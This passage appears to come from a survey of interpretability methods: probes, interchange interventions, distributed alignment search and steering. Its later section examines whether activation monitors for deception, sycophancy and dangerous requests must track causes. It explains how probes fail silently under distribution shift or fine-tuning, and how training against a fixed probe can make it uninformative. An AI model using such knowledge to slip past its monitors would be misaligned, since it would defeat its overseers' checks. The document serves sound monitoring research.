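| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
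| One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A direction for "mine" is active for black discs on Black's turns and for white discs on White's turns, so over a whole game it barely helps a linear probe tell black from white. To recover the colour, the probe would have to combine "mine" with whose turn it is using an exclusive-or (XOR) rule, which no linear probe can express. A linear probe can therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong concept, even when the model represents a closely related one linearly.

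With the right labels, a much simpler edit works. The researchers added a multiple of the probe's direction to the residual stream at every layer:

h′ = h + αd

Here d is the direction for the new state and α sets the size of the change. Changing a disc's owner this way reduced average errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the earlier method (0.12). Removing a disc from the board reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. Because this method adds a fixed direction instead of searching for an activation that satisfies the probe, its success is less likely to depend on some odd activation.

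The model may not rely only on the board to find legal moves. From about the middle of a game, it sometimes got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got the full board right. Nanda and colleagues suggest it may use a shortcut late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Editing the board still worked in 1,000 late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors. The edits therefore show that the board affects the model's predictions, but not that every prediction depends on a complete board.

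Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and recovered board features with up to 99 per cent accuracy. They call this considerably stronger evidence that such models learn the board. The result shows that the board can be decoded from many kinds of model, but showing that a model uses the board still requires editing what the probe reads.

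### Swapping a sum between two inputs

In the Othello experiments, the researchers chose the new board state. An interchange intervention instead takes the new value from another input. The researcher runs the model on a "source" input, saves part of its activations, and puts that part into a run on a "base" input.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Suppose the network first computes x + y at some location and then adds z. For the input (1, 2, 3), it outputs 6. If we replace the activation at that location with the one from (4, 5, 6), the network should compute 9 + 3 and output 12. Ablating the location could show only that the network needs it to get the sum right.

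One swap isn't enough to single out a hypothesis, though, because others can predict the same output. The table gives the predicted output for the base input (1, 2, 3) with two different sources.

| What the swapped activation contributes | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (7, 1, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 12 |
| x + y | 12 | 11 |
| x + z | 12 | 14 |
| y + z | 12 | 7 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 13 |

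The source (4, 5, 6) can't be used to tell which pair the network has added, because each of its numbers is 3 larger than the matching number in the base, so every hypothesis predicts the same output. The hypotheses predict different outputs for the source (7, 1, 5). Geiger and colleagues accept a hypothesis only if its prediction holds for every combination of base and source.

The test can also show that information a probe finds doesn't affect the output. For example, a probe might read z where the network stores x + y, because a trace of z is present there. But if swapping that activation always changes the output as x + y predicts, the trace has no effect.

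When all such predictions hold, the simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. Real networks rarely fit the algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) shows that this framework includes mediation analysis, an older method that measures how much of an input's effect passes through a chosen part of the network.

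The 2021 paper applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences with words such as "every", "some" and "not". A network based on BERT judged 88 per cent of the pairs correctly, and swaps showed that it partly followed the steps of a logical algorithm. An older type of network judged 46 per cent correctly and showed no such structure.

A network may also match different algorithms at different layers. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tests this in GPT-2 small, again with three-number sums. It measures how well each layer matches algorithms that have so far added none of the numbers, one of the three possible pairs, or all three numbers.

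### Learning which directions to swap

Interchange interventions originally swapped whole groups of neurons, but a concept may lie along a direction that involves many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a network of two neurons. Its inputs p and q are each 0 or 1, and it should answer "true" only if both are 1:

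h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, with "true" if the output is positive

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping h₁ would change p from 0 to 1 and make the answer "true" if h₁ held the value of p. But after the swap, h₁ is 0.60 and h₂ is still 0.94, so the output is −0.26 and the answer is still "false". The network represents p separately along the direction (0.94, 0.34), not in either neuron. Swapping only the part along that direction gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, so the output is 0.08 and the answer is "true".

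Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions automatically. For a set of perpendicular directions of length 1, which form the columns of a matrix V, the swap is

h_new = h_base + VVᵀ(h_source − h_base)

The second term is the difference between source and base along the chosen directions. The researcher specifies an algorithm and uses it to calculate the correct output for many swaps. Training then adjusts V until the network's outputs match those the algorithm gives, while the network's weights stay fixed.

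The Othello probes were trained only to predict the state of the board, so the model's moves after an edit were an independent check. DAS is trained to find directions that give the right output when swapped, so good results on the training swaps are weaker evidence, and new swaps are a better test.

The 2023 paper reports a test of DAS on a network that decides whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. When values were swapped along directions that DAS found in the first layer, the network's output agreed with this algorithm on up to 100 per cent of swaps. Swapping groups of neurons reached at most 60 per cent in a direct search, and 73 per cent for the groups closest to the DAS directions. DAS did no better than chance with an alternative algorithm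 that stored only the identity of the first object. These figures are for the training swaps and the best of three runs, but the alternative's poor result suggests that DAS can't make the network fit just any algorithm.

A second experiment shows that even perfect agreement can mislead. The researchers used a BERT model trained to judge sentence pairs, such as one about a man in a taxi and the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". They asked whether the model represented the relation between the two words (whether the first implies the second), and DAS found directions at layer 9 that agreed with this on all swaps. But when they searched within those directions, they could swap the identity of the first word separately, with up to 98 per cent agreement. The directions therefore represented the two words rather than the relation, which later layers could work out from them.

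### The right output by the wrong route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes another way a successful swap can mislead. The swap might produce the right output by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

Suppose a concept s is +1 or −1, and a network has three neurons:

a = s, b = 0, c = s, with output = 2b + c

The network normally uses neuron c. Neuron a also tracks the concept but does not affect the output. Neuron b is always zero, although it would affect the output if it changed. We then take a base input with s = −1 and a source input with s = +1, and swap only their components along (0.71, 0.71, 0), the direction halfway between a and b.

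| | a | b | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base after the swap | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The output changes exactly as predicted, even though c, the only neuron that normally carries the concept to the output, still has its old value. The swap picks up the difference in a between the two inputs and transfers part of it to b. DAS searches for any direction that gives the right outputs, so it could find this one.

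One check is to remove the part of the direction that later layers can't read (a in this example) and see whether the swap still works. Here it doesn't, because b is the same for the base and the source. Makelov and colleagues reported such misleading directions in GPT-2 small, in a task where the model chooses which of two names completes a sentence, and in experiments on factual recall.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in a reply that the proposed definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most people would accept, and that the tests for illusions can reject directions that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. They attribute the illusions found in real models to how the experiments trained and evaluated the directions.

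The two-neuron network for p and q shows that a correct direction can fail the check. The correct direction for p is (0.94, 0.34), but the output depends only on the sum h₁ + h₂, so part of this direction has no direct effect. Removing that part leaves the direction (0.71, 0.71). Swapping along it copies everything that affects the output, including the contribution of q. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, changing only p should give "true", but this swap gives "false".

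The activations after the swap are a better way to tell the two cases apart. Swapping the correct direction for p produces (0.60, 1.28), the same activations the network computes for the input (1, 1). The misleading swap gives b a value of 1, which no input produces. But this check isn't decisive either, since an edit can also produce unusual activations because it represents an unusual situation, such as an Othello board that can't occur in play.

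Researchers can avoid unnatural activations by changing the input instead. Amini and colleagues point out that researchers who edit activations often can't be sure they have changed only the intended property. When Amini and colleagues changed the gender of nouns in Spanish sentences, RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, was much more likely to predict "beautiful" for feminine nouns and "rational" for masculine ones. This shows that grammatical gender affects the model's output, but it doesn't show which activations carry the effect.

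### Maps that can fit anything

DAS uses only linear maps between a network and an algorithm, although the definition of causal abstraction allows any map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if any map is allowed, any network can be matched to any algorithm under assumptions they consider reasonable.

This could happen in the network that adds three numbers. Suppose that at some layer every input gives a different activation, but the network has not yet added anything. An unrestricted map could work like a lookup table, matching each activation to its input and labelling it with the values of x + y and z. Swapping x + y from the source (7, 1, 5) into the base (1, 2, 3) should give x + y = 8 and z = 3. The map could then supply the activation for (7, 1, 3), which has those values, and the network would output 11, as predicted. The swap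 would succeed because the map computed x + y, even though the network had not computed it at that layer.

Researchers faced the same problem with powerful probes, which can learn a task that the model hasn't done. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs an assumption about how networks encode information, and that without one there is no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Successful linear swaps are still informative, since a linear map can do much less of the computation itself than a nonlinear one. But a linear search can miss concepts that a network encodes nonlinearly.

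DAS can overfit even though it uses only linear maps. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues tested it on untrained networks that did no better than chance on the four-object task. In small networks, DAS couldn't raise the share of correct swaps above chance. When the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-dimensional input, the share increased because DAS had many more random directions to search. An untrained network of the same size is therefore a useful control for DAS, much as random labels are for a probe. The linear edits to Othello-GPT are stronger evidence because their directions weren't selected for their effect on the output.

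### Detection and steering on the same concepts

If good probes found the directions that control behaviour, methods that detect a concept well should also steer well. AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), tests both abilities on the same 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For detection, each method has to tell texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. For steering, it has to make the model include the concept while following an unrelated instruction. A language model then judges whether the answer contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently.

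The mean difference between the two groups of texts worked best for detection, with linear probes close behind. But the probes were among the worst methods for steering. The mean difference steered better than the probes, though still far less well than asking the model to include the concept, which worked best. Fine-tuning was second best.

We would expect the gap between probes and mean differences from the earlier two-neuron example with shared noise. But the mean difference also has a weakness, because it includes everything else that differs between the two groups of texts.

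SAE features weren't competitive at either detection or steering, even though the concepts came from descriptions of SAE features. Choosing features by labelled examples rather than by their descriptions greatly improved detection, but not steering. A feature can respond reliably to a concept in the text without making the model write about it. Wu and colleagues also introduced a method that trains a single direction for both tasks, and it did well at both. A direction trained only for detection may not steer well.

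A model may use a direction even if steering along it works poorly. Steering adds the same vector at every token, and adding enough of it to bring out a concept may make the text incoherent. A swap replaces a value with one the model produced on another input, so it can reveal an effect that steering misses. Changing the small sets of neurons that predicted tool misuse similarly had little effect on tool calls.

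### When readable directions and causal directions differ

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, compared probes with edits in models trained on both text and images to find out whether such models use something learned from images when they answer questions in words. For each model, they computed the difference between its average text and image representations, then removed the part of the activations along that direction.

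This is a removal test rather than a swap, but its prediction is more specific than most. Removing the direction should reduce accuracy on tasks that involve space, such as deciding whether a list of steps leads back to the starting point, but not on tasks such as evaluating logical expressions. The researchers subtracted the change in accuracy on the spatial task from the change on the logical task, so a positive difference means that removal harmed accuracy more on the spatial task.

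In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on the navigation task by 27.6 percentage points and raised it on logical expressions by 5.6. Removing it at layer 20 hardly affected navigation. A probe on the full activations told the two tasks apart perfectly at all 32 layers, so its accuracy did not distinguish layer 5 from the others. The probe could probably separate the tasks by their words alone, since navigation questions contain "left" and "forward" while logical ones contain "True" and "and".

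BAGEL, another of the models, has separate pathways for understanding and generating images. On the understanding pathway, a probe that used only the text–image direction distinguished the tasks with 73 per cent accuracy at layer 27, well above the average for random directions. But removing part of that direction didn't harm performance on the spatial task more than on the logical one. Removing part of the direction from the generation pathway did harm the spatial task more, by 16.8 points.

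The table also includes Qwen3-VL-8B, where the mismatch is in the opposite direction. The effect of removal was measured on different tasks in that model, so the effect sizes aren't directly comparable.

| Model | Probe on full activations | Probe on the direction alone | Difference after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 100% | 100% | 33.2 points |
| BAGEL, understanding pathway | at least 99.9% | 73% | −7.3 points (not significant) |
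| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | 54% | 30.0 points |

In Qwen3-VL-8B, random directions separated the tasks with 82.5 per cent accuracy on average, far better than the direction whose removal did selective damage. A researcher who ranked directions by probe accuracy would therefore not have picked that direction.

BAGEL may still use the spatial information on its understanding pathway, despite the result in the table. That experiment removed only 30 per cent of the activation along the direction. When Zhang and colleagues removed 16 directions instead, accuracy fell by 19.7 points on spatial tasks and by 32.3 on the others. They suggest that spatial information on this pathway is entangled with information the model needs for all kinds of tasks. They found no way to change one without the other, but a different method might succeed.

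It is also unclear what the direction in Chameleon-7B represents. The probes in the table identify the type of task, not a position in space. Probes trained only on navigation questions, using the full activations at layer 5, predicted whether the route ended ahead of or behind its start with 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 67 per cent for always choosing the more common answer. The direction that mattered for behaviour predicted the route's end poorly.

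Removing the direction may have lowered accuracy by making the model fail to give a usable answer more often, rather than by impairing its spatial reasoning. The navigation questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing should give about 50 per cent, but the unedited model scored only 41 to 47 per cent in different runs. It may therefore have often failed to give a usable answer even before the edit. Random directions of matched strength didn't have the same effect, so the damage is specific to this direction, but that comparison doesn't show whether the damage is to spatial reasoning or to the model's ability to give a usable answer.

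Restoring the missing information had less specific effects than removing it. In a run where removal lowered the score by 13.2 points, putting the direction back at the next layer recovered 8.0 of them, but random directions recovered 6.8 on average. Adding a fixed amount of the direction to every token didn't reliably help. The evidence for Chameleon-7B is therefore weaker than for Othello-GPT, where edits produced particular new moves. A comparable test would be to copy the activation along this direction from a route that returns to its start into a question about a route that doesn't, and check whether the answer changes from "no" to "yes".

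## Does a monitor need to track causes?

A monitor only needs to predict a behaviour, not control it, so it may not need to pass the removal and swapping tests. On one view, a probe needs only a correlation that holds where people use it. The opposing view is that a correlation with no causal tie to the behaviour can fail without warning when the inputs or the model change.

### What a smoke alarm needs

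A monitor can be useful without tracking causes. A smoke alarm detects particles that don't cause fires and also come from burnt toast, but people rely on it because nearly every house fire makes smoke. They also test it now and then. A company can likewise test a probe by measuring its misses and false alarms on text like the text it will monitor. Anthropic and Google used such measures to judge their probes for detecting dangerous requests.

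Requiring a probe to track causes could rule out useful monitors. Suppose a model's activations encode that a request is for a biological weapon, but the model answers it like any other request. Removing that information from the activations wouldn't change the answer, so the probe would fail a removal test, yet monitoring matters more for this model than for most. The probe has to detect a property of the request, whether or not the model acts on it.

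Monitoring an effect can also work better than monitoring a cause. A sensor on the wiring would miss a fire started by a cigarette, while a smoke alarm would detect both that fire and an electrical one. Similarly, a model may have several internal routes to the same behaviour, and a probe on one route would miss the others.

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) gives this view some support. It compares monitors trained on the computations that produced a behaviour with monitors trained without access to them. Access to the original computations consistently helped, but it raised AUC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative.

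### How a correlation fails silently

People can foresee when a smoke alarm will fail because they know why fires make smoke, but they often don't know why a probe's score correlates with a behaviour. Suppose a probe for sycophancy responds only to whether the prompt begins with "I think". In the test data, half of the model's answers are sycophantic, and 90 per cent of those follow an "I think" prompt, compared with 10 per cent of the other answers. The probe's AUC is 0.90. In a new product, 50 per cent of both the sycophantic answers and the others follow an "I think" prompt, so the AUC falls to 0.50. The probe still flags half of all prompts, so someone watching only the proportion flagged would not notice that the probe had stopped working.

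Fresh labels would reveal the failure, but they are hardest to get for behaviour that is rare or has never occurred. The deception probes that ranked honest answers above lies had been trained only on other kinds of lie. If a developer knows that the model needs what the probe measures to produce the behaviour, the developer has some reason to expect the correlation to hold on untested inputs. A high score alone doesn't provide that reason. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that even a monitor with an AUC of 0.998 may not have identified malicious content.

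### Three causal graphs

In a causal graph, each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. A probe that predicts whether a model will agree with a user's false claim could fit any of these:

- The probe reads a cause: user's opinion → measurement → agreement.
- The probe reads an effect: agreement → measurement. For example, the model writes "You're right", and the activations that follow reflect those words.
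- The probe reads a common correlate: measurement ← "I think" ← source of the prompt → false claim → agreement. The source determines both the format and the claim, but the format has no influence on the answer.

| The probe reads | New inputs | Fine-tuning | Changing the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cause | Works where the model takes the same route to agreement | Fails if the direction moves or the model starts to use another route | Agreement changes |
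| An effect | Works for any route, if agreement leaves the same trace | Fails if the trace changes | The answer already written stays the same, though later text may change |
| A correlate | Fails when format and agreement come apart | Can fail even if the measurement stays the same, because agreement changes | The probe's score changes but agreement doesn't |

A probe that reads a cause can still miss the behaviour, because the model may reach it another way. Ablation also can't distinguish the second graph from the third, because the answer stays the same in both. That distinction matters because a probe on an effect may be an excellent monitor, but a probe on the format is a poor one.

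To tell these two apart, a researcher has to change the input or the behaviour and see whether the probe's score changes with it. If adding "I think" to a prompt raises the score but doesn't make the model more likely to agree, the probe is at least partly responding to the format. This is a causal experiment too, but it tests what affects the score. A monitor always needs that evidence, and the dispute is over whether it also needs evidence of what the measured activity affects.

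### Predicting errors on unfamiliar prompts

The most direct test of the question comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly, first on familiar prompts and then on altered ones. There were five tasks:

- saying whether a price lies between two limits
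- picking the name that a sentence doesn't repeat
- naming the country a city is in
- answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU
- obeying an instruction not to reveal knowledge of Harry Potter

For each task, the researchers started from an algorithm that earlier work had proposed, and used distributed alignment search to find where the model stores the algorithm's intermediate values. In the names task, one such value is whether the answer is the first or the second name. They then compared several predictors:

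- the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its own answer
- an ordinary probe, trained on activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the answer will be right
- a causal probe, trained in the same way on the location of an intermediate value
- counterfactual simulation, which doesn't train a probe on right and wrong answers

Counterfactual simulation copies the intermediate value from the new prompt into several prompts the model is known to answer correctly. For example, if the model used its usual algorithm to pick the second name in a new sentence, copying the stored position into a sentence about Carl and Dana should make it answer "Dana". The more often these swaps produce the predicted answer, the higher the method's estimate that the original answer is correct.

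The table gives AUC on familiar prompts, followed by AUC on altered ones. For confidence, each figure is the best of four versions.

| Task and alteration | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Causal probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, in another currency | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.69 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Names, in Chinese | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 0.91 → 0.81 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
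| Cities, with examples from one country | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.90 → 0.92 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
| MMLU, with a distracting option | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, longer passage | 0.68 → 0.93 | 0.94 → 0.83 | 0.94 → 0.83 | 0.92 → 0.86 |
| Harry Potter, reworded question | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten alterations in the study. In the cities task, it also did as well on harder prompts as on easier ones. The model was right 89 per cent of the time with examples from Vietnam and 72 per cent with examples from Suriname. Between the two, the best confidence score fell from 0.93 to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

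But counterfactual simulation also differs from the probes in that it runs the model many times on each prompt. Comparing the two probes is cleaner because they differ only in where they read. In the MMLU and Harry Potter tasks, the intermediate value is at the last token anyway, so the two probes do about equally well. On the other three tasks, the causal probe's average AUC was 0.92 on familiar prompts, against 0.89 for the ordinary probe. Over the six alterations of those tasks, the averages fell to 0.81 and 0.70, so the advantage of reading a causal location grew from 0.03 to 0.11.

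A measurement can have a causal role without being predictive. Huang and colleagues found places in earlier layers where swapping activations had strong effects, but measurements there predicted errors poorly. They suggest that the model computes the values at these places easily whether or not its final answer is right.

These results support tracking causes, but the setting was favourable. The researchers already had at least a partial algorithm for each task, and nobody has a comparable one for deception. They also predicted errors, which are easy to label. Huang and colleagues report that the causal methods did no better overall than confidence on MMLU, where the questions share little beyond their format.

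### Probes after further training

Changing the model can break a probe even if the inputs stay the same. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, updated the models, and tested the unchanged probes on the new activations. The study covers 2,520 combinations of model, concept, layer, update and training sample.

Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in under 4 per cent of combinations. Fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54 per cent, depending on the method, and left about one probe in seven with an AUC below 0.70. The results also varied by concept. This table pools both kinds of update.

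| Concept | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall at 1% false positives | AUC fell by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | −0.089 | −0.07 | 57% |
| Harmful requests | −0.024 | −0.10 | 36% |
| High-stakes conversations | −0.014 | −0.12 | 21% |
| Requests a model should refuse | −0.005 | −0.03 | 8% |

The probe for high-stakes conversations lost almost no AUC, but its recall at a strict threshold fell by 12 points. A company that checked only AUC after an update could miss the drop in recall.

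In most cases the information had moved rather than disappeared. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUC. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels, by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 combinations that needed it. The standard was lenient, since recovering half of the lost AUC counted as a repair, but the probes for personal information returned almost exactly to their original level.

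*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports much better transfer. Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them to two successors of each, a chat model and a "distilled" model that had learned from reasoning written by a stronger model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on prompts from the benchmark used in training.

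Such a rotation sounds large, but simple geometry explains why it does little harm. If the scores of both classes are bell-shaped with the same spread, and their means are s standard deviations apart, then

AUC = Φ(s/√2)

An AUC of 0.93 corresponds to s = 2.09. If the two classes form round clouds, a rotation of 30 degrees multiplies s by cos 30°, or 0.87, which lowers AUC only to 0.90. AUC fell even less than this for the probes on distilled models, perhaps because some of the rotation was in directions the probes don't use.

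The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and harmless ones with similar wording, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Duan used the same set for the concept that survived best, "requests a model should refuse". The fact that probes survive on XSTest therefore doesn't show that probes for other concepts will.

A probe's threshold can also stop working while its AUC stays stable. On a second benchmark, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. On the distilled models, the same probes with the same threshold flagged 38 to 68 per cent of them, although AUC had changed by no more than 0.042.

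*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a direction's causal effect also survives post-training. In Llama-3.1-8B, a truth direction from the base model worked about as well in the chat model as the chat model's own, both for classifying statements and for steering the model between "true" and "false". Removing the chat model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98 per cent to 1 per cent, but removing the base model's refusal direction cut them only to 95 per cent. It isn't surprising that the refusal direction changed more, because teaching a model to refuse is one of the aims of turning it into a chat model.

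*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also found a mostly stable truth direction across 30 models fine-tuned to play different characters. After fine-tuning, the average score for a set of statements fell by 0.35 when measured with the original probe, and by 0.29 when measured with probes retrained on each character.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that training a model against a probe can make the probe uninformative when the probe is kept fixed during training.

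### Can a detected feature be silenced?

In a 2026 forum post, an independent researcher proposed a "necessity check" for probes. Researchers usually show that a direction detects a behaviour and that adding or subtracting it steers the behaviour. The necessity check adds a third test, which is whether ablating the direction makes the behaviour less common. Steering can work by pushing the activations somewhere the model wouldn't normally go, so it doesn't show that the model was using the direction.

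The experiments covered refusal and sycophancy, with directions from mean differences and from logistic regression. The post reports that all of the directions could steer, but not all could silence:

| Model and behaviour | Removing the mean difference | Removing the logistic regression direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Works | Works |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Fails: behaviour rises by 3 points | Works |
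| Llama-3, sycophancy | Works | No effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Fails | Fails in 3 of 4 versions of the model |

The researcher thinks the mean difference failed because correlates, such as the formality of the prompt, were mixed into it. For Gemma-2, the researcher removed the direction along which activations varied most within each class, then computed a new mean difference. Removing the new mean difference changed the behaviour by −17 points, compared with +3 for the original.

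This is weak evidence, since it comes from one person's unreviewed post on two behaviours. The post says every probe had an AUC of at least 0.91, but it also gives 0.49 for one Mistral direction. Its procedure for choosing a direction sorted all 22 test cases correctly, but the researcher had set the cutoff on the same cases. The post mentions a companion experiment in which fine-tuning also separated detection from control, but it gives no figures.

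The results fit the other evidence that a direction can detect a behaviour without controlling it. A monitor that uses the direction may still be reliable even if removing the direction doesn't stop the behaviour, because the direction may track an effect of the behaviour.

### Which evidence each use requires

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts claims about models into three levels: what occurs together, what happens after an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. It argues that researchers often have evidence for the first kind of claim but describe it in the language of the other two. The three main uses of a probe correspond roughly to these levels.

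Screening requires only a correlation, but people should test that correlation in the setting where they rely on it. They should measure recall at the false-positive rate they can tolerate, on recent inputs and on harmless text that resembles the target. They should also compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the words. On XSTest, Tsatsos's probes beat such a classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC, but on a second benchmark the lead was as small as 0.03 for one model. People have to repeat these tests after each fine-tuning, and they also need to test the response to an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* describes a monitor with an AUC of 0.94 that could make an AI agent less successful when someone acted on its warnings.

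Explaining a model's decision requires more than monitoring the model. The weights and activations of a linear probe fully explain why the probe flagged a text, but not why the model answered as it did. To explain the answer, a researcher has to change the value the probe measures inside the model in that particular case, ideally with an interchange intervention.

To edit behaviour, developers need evidence that the intervention changes the target and little else in the version of the model they will use. The effect of steering can differ greatly between versions. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) steered Pythia-1.4B towards the right answer when it had confused which word belonged to which name in a list. This corrected 9 of 324 errors in a version saved after 1,000 training steps, and 239 of 298 in one saved after 8,000 steps.
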